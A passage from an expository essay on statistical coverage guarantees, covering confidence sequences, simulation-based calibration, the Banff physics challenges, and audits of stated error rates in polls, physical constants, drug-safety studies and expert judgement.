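The intervals so far assume that the researcher does not use the results to decide when to stop. A 95 per cent confidence sequence does not need this assumption. It gives an interval after every observation, and with probability at least 95 per cent, all of these intervals contain θ. As *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020) notes, this is equivalent to requiring 95 per cent coverage whenever the researcher decides to stop.

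Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement*, show how to get one from any prior that does not rule out the true value. For each θ, compute

R(θ) = prior density at θ / posterior density at θ,

and keep every θ for which R(θ) is below 20. By Bayes' rule, R(θ) is also the average of the likelihood over the prior, divided by the likelihood at θ. It is therefore large when the prior as a whole predicted the data much better than θ did.

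The proof treats R(θ) as the fortune of a gambler who starts with £1 and bets against θ. Each new observation x multiplies the fortune by q(x)/p(x), where p(x) is the probability of x under θ and q(x) is the probability that the prior and the earlier data gave to it. If θ is the true value, the average multiplier is

Σ p(x) × q(x)/p(x) = Σ q(x) = 1,

so the game is fair. A quantity like this multiplier, which is never negative and averages at most 1 when the hypothesis is true, is called an e-value.

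In 1939 the French mathematician Jean Ville proved that the probability of ever reaching £20 in a fair game of this kind is at most 5 per cent. Suppose the gambler stops on reaching £20, which happens with probability r. The average final fortune is then at least £20r, but it cannot exceed the initial £1, so r is at most 5 per cent. The probability of ever dropping the true θ is therefore at most 5 per cent.

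In the running example, the ratio after one reading is

R(θ) = (1/√2) × exp((x − θ)²/2 − x²/4),

so the rule keeps each θ for which (x − θ)² is at most 6.68 + x²/2. The half-width of the interval is 2.6 for a reading of 0, 3.3 for a reading of 3 and 7.5 for a reading of 10. The half-width of the credible interval is 1.39 in all three cases. A prior that conflicts with the data thus costs width instead of coverage.

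The interval is wider than necessary for someone who stops after one reading, because it covers θ at least 99.5 per cent of the time, whatever the value of θ. The unused part of the allowed 5 per cent error rate is reserved for later looks at the data. After 100 readings with an average near 0, the half-width is 0.33, compared with 0.20 for the ordinary confidence interval. If the average is near 5, the half-width is 0.59, so a bad prior still widens the interval after many readings.

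This largely solves the stopping-rule problem. If θ is zero, a researcher who keeps sampling until the interval excludes zero will succeed at most 5 per cent of the time. Yudkowsky's coin simulation, in which 3.2 per cent of runs reached a likelihood ratio of 20, illustrates Ville's inequality. A referee can recompute the interval without knowing the sampling plan, but must know that the researcher chose the prior before seeing the data.

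*Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) proves that when an exact hypothesis is true, the posterior odds against it, starting from even odds, are a fair game of this kind. A Bayesian who rejects at odds of 20 to 1 therefore has a Type I error rate of at most 5 per cent under any stopping rule.

In 1970, Robbins published a confidence sequence based on likelihood ratios. *Confidence Estimation via Sequential Likelihood Mixing* (2025) reviews a version that replaces the prior with estimates computed from earlier observations. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) reports that a later extension of Ville's inequality covers flat priors. *SLICE* (2026) combines e-values with conformal methods for models whose likelihood ratios cannot be computed.

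### What the guarantee costs

The most obvious objection is the width of the intervals. The table compares the 95 per cent intervals in the running example. They all use the same prior, except the ordinary confidence interval, which uses none.

| Reading | Credible | Ordinary confidence | Pratt | Calibrated credible | Confidence sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.39 to 1.39 | −1.96 to 1.96 | −1.64 to 1.64 | −1.64 to 1.64 | −2.59 to 2.59 |
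| 3 | 0.11 to 2.89 | 1.04 to 4.96 | 0.43 to 4.64 | −1.64 to 4.64 | −0.34 to 6.34 |
| 10 | 3.61 to 6.39 | 8.04 to 11.96 | 2.79 to 11.64 | −1.64 to 11.64 | 2.47 to 17.53 |

The prior helps only when the reading is close to what it predicted. The calibrated interval is especially long for a reading of 10 because it must be symmetric around the posterior mean, which the prior has pulled down to 5. For single parameters, Liu and colleagues search only the side of the boundary that contains the value in question, which in this example would give Pratt's interval.

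*Confidence intervals for the normal mean utilizing prior information* (2007) criticises Pratt's intervals because their expected length grows without limit as θ moves away from the prior, even when the data plainly contradict the prior. *Bayes-assisted Confidence Regions* (2024) shows that the length stays bounded if the prior has heavy enough tails, meaning that it gives extreme values more probability than a normal prior does. This is a good solution and has little downside, since hardly anyone who chooses a normal prior means to treat a value of 10 as practically impossible.

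Guaranteeing coverage often makes intervals only modestly longer when the prior is not badly wrong. *Constructing confidence intervals for constrained parameters via valid prior-free inferential models* (2026) compares Bayesian intervals with intervals that have guaranteed coverage and use no prior. The guaranteed intervals were always longer, but in some settings only slightly. The coverage of the Bayesian intervals fell well below the stated level for some values of the parameter.

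A subjective Bayesian will object that the 95 per cent is no longer a degree of belief. In the running example, the posterior probability of Pratt's interval is 98 per cent for a reading of 0, 93 per cent for a reading of 3 and 99.9 per cent for a reading of 10, and someone who believes the prior has no reason to call all three 95 per cent. Liu and colleagues reply that priors in applied work rarely represent beliefs. Their calibrated levels form a possibility measure and are not meant as probabilities. The objection still holds when a researcher's prior represents real knowledge, and it is then sensible to report the posterior as well.

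Conformal prediction guarantees coverage for the next observation, which is easier than guaranteeing coverage for a parameter θ. The analyst can rank the next observation among earlier ones of the same kind, but has no earlier values of θ to rank against. *Conformalized Bayesian Inference, with Applications to Random Partition Models* (2025) applies conformal methods to parameters by ranking draws from the posterior. The resulting region has guaranteed coverage for further draws from that posterior, but that does not guarantee how often the region would contain a fixed true value.

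All these guarantees depend on how the data arise. If the instrument drifts upwards by two standard deviations after the first 20 readings, the readings are no longer exchangeable, and the conformal region's coverage of the next reading falls to roughly 60 per cent. Calibration and the confidence sequence above need a correct sampling model. If the instrument's errors are twice as large as assumed, the confidence sequence's coverage after one reading drops from at least 99.5 per cent to about 90 per cent for some values of θ, and more looks at the data reduce it further. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not protect against a wrong likelihood. The method also does not directly apply to discrete data, and its results can change when the analyst expresses the parameters on a different scale.

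Some confidence sequences need much weaker assumptions. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* covers the average of any quantity with known upper and lower limits, without a model for its distribution. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas treat samples from a fixed population, such as the farms in Neyman's survey, where the only randomness is the order in which the official draws them. In their example, an urn holds 650 green and 350 red balls. After 61 draws the intervals for the two colours no longer overlap, so the observer can conclude that most balls are green. After all 1,000 draws the interval shrinks to the exact count. The guarantee holds for any prior that gives every possible count some probability. It depends on the random draw, which an auditor can watch.

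## Checking a stated error rate by simulation

A proof of coverage applies to a formula, but the software that computes published intervals often uses approximations that no proof covers. Simulation can test the whole procedure, because the programmer sets the true value of θ and can count how often the intervals contain it. In 1977 Neyman recommended simulation to any "incredulous reader" who doubted that the error rates of many unrelated tests would average out to the stated levels. He suggested inventing a few hundred testing problems, making the hypothesis true in at least 100 and false in at least 100 others, and having a computer generate the data and run the tests.

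Neyman also used simulation to check his two 90 per cent intervals based on ten uniform observations. A computer generated 100 samples, 20 for each of five values of θ, and he judged from the plots that both intervals contained θ close to 90 per cent of the time. This was a weak test, since an interval with exactly 90 per cent coverage can easily contain θ in anywhere from 84 to 96 of 100 samples.

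### Coverage at a fixed θ

The standard recipe today has the same steps and many more runs:

1. Choose a value of θ.
2. Generate a data set from the sampling model with that θ.
3. Compute the interval from the data alone, and record whether it contains θ.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. The share of hits estimates the coverage at that θ.
5. Move to the next θ on a grid of values and start again.

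If the true coverage is 95 per cent, the standard error of the estimated coverage after N runs is √(0.95 × 0.05/N). With 10,000 runs that is 0.2 percentage points, so a result of 94.8 per cent is compatible with 95 per cent coverage and a result of 94 per cent is not. With 100 runs the standard error is 2.2 points.

For the credible interval in the running example, this method reproduces the coverage calculated earlier, from 99.4 per cent at θ = 0 to 1.3 per cent at θ = 5. If the program instead draws a new θ from the prior for each data set, the coverage is 95 per cent. Liu and colleagues tested their calibrated regions both ways. Drug companies use the first method, with θ fixed, to show regulators the Type I error rate of a planned trial. The second is also used to test software.

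### Simulation-based calibration

Many Bayesian models have no formula for the posterior, so software produces random draws from it. A bug can go unnoticed because nobody knows the right answer. Samantha Cook, Andrew Gelman and Donald Rubin proposed a check in 2006, and Sean Talts and colleagues developed it into simulation-based calibration in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (2018). The programmer draws a true value from the prior, simulates a data set with it, and has the software take, say, 99 independent posterior draws. The rank of the true value is the number of draws below it, from 0 to 99. After many repetitions, a histogram of the ranks should be flat.

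The true value came from the prior and the data came from the sampling model, so by Bayes' rule the true value is itself a random draw from the posterior for those data. It has the same distribution as the other 99 draws, so it is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions.

Suppose the programmer in the running example enters the posterior's variance, 0.5, in place of its standard deviation, 0.71. The draws are then too close together, and the true value lands in the outermost 5 per cent of positions about 17 per cent of the time. The histogram is U-shaped, the usual sign that a posterior is too narrow. A peak in the middle means that the posterior is too wide.

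*Black-box Bayesian inference for economic agent-based models* (2022) explains the check by noting that the average of the posteriors over all simulated data sets should equal the prior. In the running example, the posterior means have a variance of 0.5 across data sets, and each posterior has a variance of 0.5, so the total is 1, the variance of the prior. With the bug, the total is only 0.75.

Software that ignored the data and returned draws from the prior would also satisfy this identity and produce uniform ranks. *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (2022) detects such software by also ranking quantities that depend on the data, such as the likelihood. The true value produced the data, so it tends to fit them better than a random draw from the prior. In the running example, the true value has the higher likelihood about 70 per cent of the time, compared with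 50 per cent if the software were correct. The paper adds "checking" to the method's name because the method measures departures from calibration but does not correct them.

The check cannot reveal a bad prior, because it draws the true values from that prior. A prior with half the true spread lowers the factory's coverage to 78.5 per cent, but it would still give uniform ranks. The check also misses a wrong sampling model, because that model generates the simulated data. Talts and colleagues claim to validate algorithms only "within the scope of a given Bayesian joint distribution", meaning a given prior and sampling model. Gelman is therefore right that prior-averaged coverage is uninformative about a method, but the check works well on software for the same reason. The prior and model are right by construction, so any departure from 95 per cent beyond chance must come from the computation.

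The check takes a lot of computation because the software has to analyse every simulated data set. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) describes a faster option, simulating one data set from a known value and seeing whether the posterior recovers it, though a single miss is only weak evidence that the stated error rate is wrong.

Software can also work well for most data sets but fail on the one being analysed. Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior SBC*, address this by drawing the true values from the posterior for the observed data. They simulate new data from each value, compute the posterior given the observed and new data together, and rank the true value as before. This concentrates the test on plausible values of θ, though the starting draws usually come from the software under test. The method does not test the prior.

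### The Banff challenges

A statistician who tests a new method by simulation also chooses the test cases, and may keep adjusting the method until the results look good. Particle physicists have dealt with this by letting an outsider generate the data. In July 2006, 40 physicists and statisticians met in Banff, Canada. According to *Open statistical issues in particle physics* (2008), there were so many techniques for setting upper limits that the participants wanted to compare them under the same conditions.

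The task was to set an upper limit on the strength s of a signal, such as the production rate of a new particle. The detector also counts background events, at an unknown rate b, and its sensitivity ε is unknown too. There are three counts, each with a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events:

- the main count, with mean εs + b
- a background measurement, with mean tb
- a sensitivity measurement, with mean uε

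The constants t and u are known. The physicist Joel Heinrich prepared three files with about 170,000 cases in all. In two files each case had one set of three counts, and in the third each had ten sets, called channels, with the same s but different backgrounds and sensitivities. Entrants returned 90 and 99 per cent upper limits. Edlefsen, Liu and Dempster, who entered the contest, report in *Estimating limits from Poisson counting data using Dempster–Shafer analysis* (2008) that only the evaluator knew which values of s would count until all the entries were in. To compute coverage, Heinrich weighted each submitted limit by the probability of its data under a given s, so he could score the same entry at every s.

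Heinrich (2008), in *Review of the Banff Challenge on Upper Limits*, reports on eleven methods:

| Kind of method | Entries | Measured coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Profile likelihood, which sets b and ε to their best-fitting values for each s | 2 | Close to the stated level; a little low with ten channels; one version erratic for weak signals |
| Higher-order likelihood, a refined approximation | 1 | Often too low for weak signals |
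| Bayesian or similar | 5 | Two too low with ten channels, two slightly low, one right on two files and too high on the third |
| Mixed, with priors only for b and ε | 2 | Slightly too high |
| Fully frequentist | 1 | Moderately too high |

Every method applied to all three files had coverage that was at least moderately off on one of them, though Heinrich considered most of the methods usable. The simplest profile likelihood method did about as well as the elaborate Bayesian ones with far less computing. On one file, the 90 per cent limits from Edlefsen and colleagues' Bayesian-style entry had about 95 per cent coverage, which was too high.

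Coverage was not the only criterion, since an entrant could have achieved 90 per cent coverage by making nine limits in ten infinite and the rest zero. Heinrich also calculated the posterior probability that s was below each limit, using flat priors for most of the work. For some of the 90 per cent limits, this probability was only 2 per cent. With one event in the main count, the limit from one profile likelihood method fell to 0.025 when the background count was 95 and jumped to 1.37 when it was 96. The frequentist method, designed to have at least the stated coverage everywhere, sometimes gave a limit of exactly zero, as in Cousins's problem. Heinrich concluded that such intervals deserve investigation even when coverage is correct.

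The contest also revealed bugs, which Heinrich called "a ubiquitous problem". Several entrants submitted corrected entries after seeing the first coverage plots. The published figures therefore reflect some corrections, and are probably better than the same people would have achieved without an outside check.

Paul Baines, who had submitted two of the Bayesian entries, later worked with Xiao-Li Meng to find a prior whose credible intervals would have their stated coverage in the single-channel problem. Baines and Meng (2008), in *Probability Matching Priors in LHC Physics*, found strong signs that no such prior exists. Two approximate solutions, one of them the Jeffreys prior, still had excellent coverage over a wide range of s in 110,000 simulated data sets. With eight or more channels, coverage often deteriorated.

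### Claiming a discovery

Thomas Junk of Fermilab, the American particle physics laboratory, set a second challenge, which he described in CERN's *Proceedings of the PHYSTAT 2011 Workshop* (2011). Entrants had to say which of 20,000 simulated data sets contained a signal, with a Type I error rate of at most 1 per cent. In the first problem, the signal was a bump at an unknown position on a smoothly falling background of known shape. Searching every position gives many chances of a false alarm, and all the entrants allowed for this. The error rates were measured on the 15,400 data sets with no signal, so their standard error was about 0.1 percentage points. Nearly all the rates were below 1 per cent. The exception was a Bayesian entry whose two thresholds for claiming a discovery both produced too many false alarms. Junk estimated that with a stricter threshold it would have performed about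 as well as the others.

In the second problem, entrants received 5,000 simulated events for the signal and for each of the two backgrounds, instead of formulas. Junk (2023), looking back in *Banff Challenge 3*, reports that more results had error rates above the stated level than in the first problem. One would expect this when analysts have to estimate the sampling model, though the problems also differed in other ways.

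Even this check needed a prior for the background rate. The Type I error rate depends on the true background rate, and Junk pointed out that a requirement to control the error rate for "all" background rates means little until someone specifies the range. One can report the error rate at each background rate, the highest error rate over a fixed range, or an average. Junk chose the average, drawing the background rate for each data set from a normal distribution.

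The third challenge, which Junk presented in 2023, tests what happens when common assumptions fail. A standard way to estimate the background assumes that two measured features are independent in background events, and that the amount of signal leaking into the control regions is known. Both assumptions are false in the challenge data. Entrants get simulated samples with some of the possible distortions, but the data may contain others.

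A larger contest, in 2024, used simulated Higgs boson data with six kinds of hidden distortion, such as errors in the detector's energy scale. The organisers ran the entrants' programs on 1,000 trials of 100 simulated experiments each (Chakkappai, Bhimji and colleagues, *Fair Universe Higgs Uncertainty Challenge*, 2025). Entrants had to give a 68.27 per cent interval for the signal strength, and the score rewarded short intervals but penalised coverage that was too low or too high. Two entries shared first place because the organisers could not reliably rank them. *Higgs Signal Strength Estimation with Machine Learning under Systematic Uncertainties* (2025) gives their average coverage as 66.8 and 67.0 per cent, with average interval lengths of 0.46 and 0.50. The method proposed in that paper also had 67.0 per cent coverage, in 50,000 simulated experiments. Its shortfall from 68.27 per cent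 is too large to be due to chance with that many experiments, but it is small for a problem with six hidden distortions.

### Neural networks that estimate posteriors

In many sciences the sampling model is a program that can simulate data for any θ, but its likelihood can't be written down. Simulation-based inference often handles this by training a neural network on many simulated pairs of θ and data to produce an approximate posterior for new data. A trained network usually computes a posterior almost immediately, so researchers can easily test it on thousands of further simulated data sets. They usually measure coverage averaged over the prior, where any deviation from the stated level beyond chance is again due to an error in the computation.

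*A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?* (Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues, 2021) reported the first large tests and found that every algorithm tested could be overconfident, including older ones without neural networks. Combining several networks reduced the problem. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026) revisits these results and argues that, since no approximation will be perfect, researchers should at least avoid overconfidence. Science works by ruling out false hypotheses, and a posterior that is too narrow can rule out true ones. This rule is good for intervals but less safe for the probability of a single event, because a wider posterior for a satellite's position, for example, can make a collision look less likely.

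Much of the overconfidence comes from training the network on too few simulations. *Modeling multi-agent motion dynamics in immersive rooms* (2025) trained networks to infer how people or other agents react to each other as they move. Networks trained on a fixed set of 3,000 or 30,000 simulations generally had coverage below the stated level. Online training, which generates new simulations while the network learns, did better.

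Online training is practical only when simulations take little compute. For more demanding simulators, *Conservative neural posterior estimation via distributionally robust training* (Laplante, Hikida and colleagues, 2026) changes the training objective. A network trained on few simulations tends to overfit them and produce overconfident posteriors. To counter this, the method trains the network to do well on the worst case among all data distributions close to the simulated sample. This consistently improved coverage on standard test problems, but it does not guarantee coverage on a new one.

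In *Program Synthesis for Simulation-Based Inference* (2026), a network that estimates the three parameters of a damped oscillator showed mild undercoverage in 200 test cases. With so few cases, the standard error is 1.5 percentage points at the 95 per cent level and 3.5 at the 50 per cent level, so the test could not measure a small shortfall precisely. As with simulation-based calibration, a network that passes such a test has learned the posterior for its simulator and prior well on average, but its coverage can still be very poor at a particular θ.

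### Values and errors that nobody simulates

A simulation at fixed values of θ shows coverage only at those values. For example, the Jeffreys prior gives a 95 per cent upper limit for the average number μ of rare events. Coverage of this limit is 100, 95.0, 96.0 and 97.0 per cent at μ = 1, 3, 5 and 7, which is at least the stated 95 per cent each time. But at μ = 1.93, just above the limit for a count of zero, coverage is only 85.5 per cent.

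A finer grid would solve this problem when there are few parameters, but ten values for each of 20 parameters make 10²⁰ combinations. Liu and colleagues therefore search for the worst case, though the search can stop before finding it. Researchers also have to decide where the grid ends. *Frequentist Coverage Properties of Uncertainty Intervals for Weak Poisson Signals* (2008) compared methods for average backgrounds between 0.2 and 2, and left open how they compare at higher backgrounds. In the Banff challenge, Heinrich's coverage curves used one representative background and sensitivity for each file. Other values made no significant difference, but the submitted cases allowed only a narrow range, roughly 2.5 to 3.5 for the background in the first file. Neyman's construction avoids these gaps because it guarantees coverage at every parameter value.

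Neither a proof nor a simulation can show that the sampling model describes the real experiment. The Higgs contest tested whether programs could cope with six kinds of distortion, all of which the organisers had written into the simulation. Junk's 2023 talk distinguishes uncertainties that measurements constrain, uncertainties that rest on theory or educated guesses, and errors that nobody thought of or that someone wrongly dismissed. The last group includes the loose cable that led the OPERA experiment to measure neutrinos travelling faster than light, and the inadequate background model that led the UA1 experiment to mistakenly report discovering the top quark. If the UA1 physicists had simulated their experiment with that model, their error rate would have looked correct.

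## Checking a stated error rate against values learned later

Unlike simulations, published measurements contain every kind of error that scientists make. If the true values later become known, an auditor can count how many of the published intervals contained them. This requires no prior or sampling model.

### How many cases an audit needs

A fair audit needs many statements, made before anyone knew the answers, and a reliable way to learn the answers afterwards. It should also cover all the statements or a random sample of them, because people who choose which results to submit can produce almost any error rate they like.

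Suppose the stated level is 95 per cent and the actual coverage is c. The auditor rejects the claim if a sound method would produce that many misses less than 5 per cent of the time, and wants an 80 per cent chance of catching the shortfall. The number of independent cases required is about

n = [(1.645 × √(0.95 × 0.05) + 0.842 × √(c(1 − c))) / (0.95 − c)]².

A standard normal variable stays below 1.645 with probability 95 per cent and below 0.842 with probability 80 per cent.

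| Actual coverage | Cases needed |
|---|---|
| 94% | 3,100 |
| 90% | 150 |
| 85% | 43 |
| 78.5% | about 20 |

The last row is the coverage of the running example's credible interval when the true values are twice as spread out as the prior. The formula treats the number of misses as normally distributed, which is crude for so few cases. An exact calculation gives 25.

An auditor checking 150 intervals from 15 laboratories has only 15 independent cases if each laboratory's intervals all contain the true value or all miss it, depending on whether its one instrument is sound or faulty.

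Many published results cannot be audited. *Quantifying Errors in Chemical Kinetics* (2026) examined 330 published rate constants from 57 years of research on how fast permanganate reacts with other chemicals. For 118 of them, the researchers gave no numerical uncertainty. Another 73 were in papers that the auditors could not obtain or that did not contain the reported value. Only 36 came with a full description of what the uncertainty meant, such as whether "±" stood for a standard deviation or a confidence interval, and none of the 330 had an uncertainty that accounted for every relevant source of error.

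### Election polls

Election polls estimate a value that becomes public on a fixed date. *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls* (Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues, 2018) compared 4,221 polls from the last three weeks of campaigns with the results of 608 state-level US elections between 1998 and 2014. Most pollsters calculate their 95 per cent margin of error as if they had drawn a simple random sample of voters, which gives about ±3.5 percentage points for 800 people.

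| Office | Polls | Typical error (points) | Error expected from random sampling | Coverage of 95 per cent intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senator | 1,646 | 3.7 | 2.0 | 73% |
| Governor | 1,079 | 3.9 | 2.1 | 74% |
| President | 1,496 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 88% |

The typical error is the square root of the average squared error. The intervals missed about 440 of the 1,646 Senate results, compared with about 80 expected from their stated error rate.

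Across all the elections the polls favoured neither party, but polls of the same election tended to be wrong in the same direction, by an average of 2.1 points for senators, 2.3 for governors and 1.2 for presidents. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues suggest that this is because pollsters struggle to reach the same groups of people and use similar rules to guess who will vote. Averaging ten Senate polls reduces the sampling error from 2.0 points to about 0.6 but leaves all of the shared bias. Polls for different offices in the same state and year also tended to err together. The 4,221 polls therefore amount to far fewer independent cases, though several hundred elections are more than enough to show that the 73 per cent coverage is below the stated 95 per cent.

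Most polling error probably does not come from voters changing their minds after they are polled. In a second set of polls, Shirani-Mehr and colleagues found that the typical error was about the same a month before the election as a week before, though this does not rule out a swing in the last few days.

They recommend that pollsters add the historical error to the margins they report, which would give roughly ±7 points instead of ±4 for a Senate poll. *Survey Statistics* (2026), a post on Andrew Gelman's blog, uses the same data to explain this "total margin of error". It starts from a Bayesian margin, which assumes that the pollster can reach everyone, that everyone replies accurately and that the model is right. Real polls break these assumptions, so the Bayesian margin is too narrow as well.

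A single famous failure is weaker evidence than this record. On the day before the 2016 presidential election, the *New York Times* gave Hillary Clinton an 85 per cent chance of winning. She lost, but an outcome with a 15 per cent probability is not very surprising.

### Physical constants

Measurement never reveals the exact value of a physical constant, so researchers check a stated error against later, more precise measurements. In 1912 the American physicist Robert Millikan measured the charge of the electron. Fifteen years later his result turned out to be wrong by 0.6 per cent, or three of his standard deviations, because he had used a faulty value for the viscosity of air. Henrion and Fischhoff give this example in *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (2002, first published in 1986).

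Jeng's *A selected history of expectation bias in physics* (2005) summarises a comparison of reported values of several physical constants with the best later ones. The error bars were too small for every constant but one. The exception was the ratio between two definitions of the ohm, the unit of electrical resistance, which should equal exactly 1. The reported ratios were so much closer to 1 than their error bars implied that this would happen by chance only once in 200 times. Jeng concludes that experimenters who knew the right answer somehow steered towards it.

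A similar effect may explain why measurements of the speed of light clustered around one value for years and then jumped to another, often many error bars away. Agreement between scientists is therefore poor evidence that they are right. Before 1973, six measurements of a slight asymmetry between matter and antimatter agreed reasonably well, but later, more accurate measurements differ from the average of those six by about seven standard deviations. Nobody has found the fault in the earlier experiments.

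Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, collected 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities and compared measurements of the same quantity with each other, which avoided the need for true values. If the measurements are independent and their standard errors are accurate, only 4.6 per cent of pairs should differ by more than 2√(u₁² + u₂²), where u₁ and u₂ are the two standard errors.

| Field | Pairs differing by more than 2 combined standard errors | By more than 5 |
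|---|---|---|
| Expected if the errors are normal | 4.6% | 0.00006% |
| Particle physics | 16% | 2.4% |
| Nuclear physics | 16% | 3.3% |
| Medicine | 18% | 2.0% |
| Fundamental constants | 22% | 7.8% |
| Comparisons between laboratories | 35% | 12% |

In the last row, several laboratories measured the same thing, such as a sample of unknown age, without knowing the expected value or each other's results, and they disagreed the most. In physics, measurements published at about the same time agreed better than those published years apart, so researchers' expectations probably hide some of the disagreement. Two measurements that share a mistake will also agree, so Bailey's figures understate how often intervals miss the truth.

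Some errors are impossible to anticipate. During the first five years of CERN's Large Electron–Positron collider, nobody there realised that electric trains on a nearby railway were leaking current through the machine and disturbing its measurements of the mass of the Z boson. Experience with one kind of measurement can still produce good error bars. Results from six leading national laboratories came much closer to the normal curve when they compared standards of mass, length and similar quantities, but the same laboratories did no better than others at chemical analysis, such as measuring the mercury in salmon.

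In *Underestimation of Hubble constant error bars*, López-Corredoira (2024) examined 163 values of the Hubble constant, the expansion rate of the universe, published between 1976 and 2019. Of these, 11.7 per cent were more than three standard errors from the weighted average, compared with an expected 0.27 per cent. A curve fitted to all the deviations implies that a nominal 95 per cent interval contains the average only about 77 per cent of the time.

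López-Corredoira uses this record to discount a well-known conflict. In 2019 a value based on exploding stars differed by 4.4 standard errors from one based on radiation left over from the early universe. In the past, deviations that large have occurred about as often as deviations of 2.1 standard errors should if the error bars were accurate. López-Corredoira rejects the possible objection that astronomers now understand why the old error bars were too small, arguing that the astronomers of the 1970s were just as confident and that even the values published since 2001 are too scattered for their error bars.

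The scatter is real, but the discount is harder to justify, because the average of 163 disputed values is not the true value and many of the measurements share data. If the standard theory of the universe is wrong, the two methods may both be accurate and still disagree, and a rule that counts every past disagreement as an error would hide the discovery that the theory is wrong.

### Drug-safety studies

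Insurance claims and hospital records allow researchers to study side effects in very large numbers of patients. But doctors do not prescribe at random, so patients who take a drug differ from those who don't. The size of a real side effect is seldom known for certain, so researchers check stated error rates on questions where the answer is known to be "no effect".

The drugs dabigatran and warfarin, for example, both prevent blood clots, and there is no reason to think that either causes ingrowing nails. A sound study comparing them should therefore find a risk ratio of 1 for ingrowing nails. Researchers call such a question a negative control. *Improving reproducibility by using high-throughput observational studies with empirical calibration* describes a search for negative controls among well-studied outcomes that the medical literature, side-effect reports and product labels do not link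 to the drug. The raw data may still show an association, as they will if doctors give an antidepressant mainly to elderly patients, who have more ingrowing nails. A good method should remove that association.

Schuemie, Hripcsak and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical confidence interval calibration for population-level effect estimation studies*, repeated four published analyses of gastrointestinal bleeding with about 50 negative controls each. They also made positive controls, with a known effect, by adding simulated cases to the negative controls. For example, if n patients on dabigatran had an ingrowing nail, adding another n simulated cases doubles the risk. The table shows how many 95 per cent intervals contained the true ratio before and after a correction.

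| Analysis | No effect: before | After | Fourfold risk: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dabigatran and warfarin, unadjusted | 47% | 98% | 22% | 98% |
| Dabigatran and warfarin, adjusted for differences between patients | 88% | 94% | 84% | 96% |
| Antidepressants, patients with and without bleeding | 30% | 96% | 6% | 91% |
| Antidepressants, same patients on and off the drug | 60% | 92% | 38% | 94% |

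The correction uses the controls to estimate the bias of each method. On a logarithmic scale, it assumes that

average estimate = a + b × log(true ratio),

and lets the spread of the bias depend on the true ratio in a similar way. For the third analysis, a is 0.32 and b is 0.95. When a drug has no effect, this method therefore finds a ratio of about 1.38 on average, and the bias varies around that average with a standard deviation of about 0.18 on the log scale. The corrected interval contains every true ratio that could plausibly have produced the observed estimate, given both the bias and the random error. This is Neyman's construction with a sampling model learned from the controls.

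The published version of the third analysis reported a ratio of 2.38, with an interval from 2.08 to 2.72. If it had the same bias as the repetition, the corrected interval would run from about 1.2 to 2.6. The correction hardly changed the second analysis, which had little bias.

Schuemie and colleagues tested the correction on controls that they had left out when estimating the bias, and coverage was again close to 95 per cent. With about 50 controls per analysis, however, the test cannot distinguish 95 per cent from 90. The simulated cases reproduce only the differences between patients that the database records. The correction also assumes that the bias in the question of interest resembles the bias in the controls. For instance, doctors might avoid one of the two drugs for patients who bleed easily, and a control such as ingrowing nails would not reveal it. *Assessing the effectiveness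 of empirical calibration under different bias scenarios* (2022) mentions a study of influenza vaccination whose control was closer to its question. The study used hospital admissions for injury, which the vaccine cannot prevent, to see whether vaccinated people were healthier from the start.

The audit can also support a study's stated error rate. *Comparative safety and effectiveness of alendronate versus raloxifene in women with osteoporosis* reports that 91 to 96 per cent of its intervals for negative controls contained 1, depending on the data source, and that its correction made little difference.

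Selection is a separate problem, because journals mostly print striking results. According to slides from OHDSI, a research network to which Schuemie belongs, 85 per cent of 29,982 estimates from 11,758 published papers were significant at the 5 per cent level. When the network ran every comparison in a large set and corrected the results, only 11 per cent were significant. Part of the gap may arise because researchers choose questions where they have reason to expect an effect, but that is unlikely to explain all of it.

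### Expert judgement

Experts also give ranges based on judgement, and people without training are very bad at this. In *Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd* (2024), participants gave ranges that were supposed to contain the true value 90 per cent of the time, but only 30 to 35 per cent did. Weather forecasters do much better. They have years of practice at stating probabilities, and they see the outcome the next day.

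Experts on rare events, such as failures of nuclear plants, get no such feedback. Roger Cooke's remedy is to ask them additional "seed" questions from the same field, to which the analyst knows the answers. Each expert gives three numbers for every question, below which the true value should lie with probability 5, 50 and 95 per cent. These divide the possible values into four ranges with probabilities p of 0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05. If s is the share of N true values that fell in each range, the test statistic is

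2N × Σ s × ln(s/p).

For a well-calibrated expert and a large N, this statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The expert's calibration score is the probability, under that distribution, of a value at least as large as the one observed.

Suppose an expert answers ten questions, and 1, 4, 5 and 0 of the true values fall in the expert's four ranges. The statistic is 1.5 and the score is 0.68. If the counts are instead 3, 2, 2 and 3, six of the ten true values fall outside the expert's 90 per cent range, the statistic is 15 and the score is 0.002. Cooke multiplies the score by a measure of how narrow the expert's ranges are, and uses the result to weight the expert's answers to the real questions. Experts who score below a chosen threshold get no weight.

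Ten questions are enough to expose gross overconfidence but not moderate overconfidence. The method also assumes that an expert who does well on the seed questions will do well on the others, which is hardest to check where it matters most. Still, it gives outsiders some evidence beyond the expert's reputation. Fischhoff argues in *Communicating Uncertainty* (Issues in Science and Technology) that nobody can know how good experts' judgements are unless the experts state their confidence explicitly and someone compares it with experience. Many experts are reluctant to state their confidence or compare it with experience.

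### Why the intervals missed

In most of these records, the intervals failed because of bias or a wrong model. Their formulas usually describe random error correctly but leave out errors that affect every observation alike. More data reduces the random error but not the bias, so coverage falls as studies grow. If the bias equals one standard error, a 95 per cent interval has 83 per cent coverage. With four times as much data, the bias equals two standard errors and coverage is 48 per cent. With sixteen times the original data, coverage is 2 per cent.

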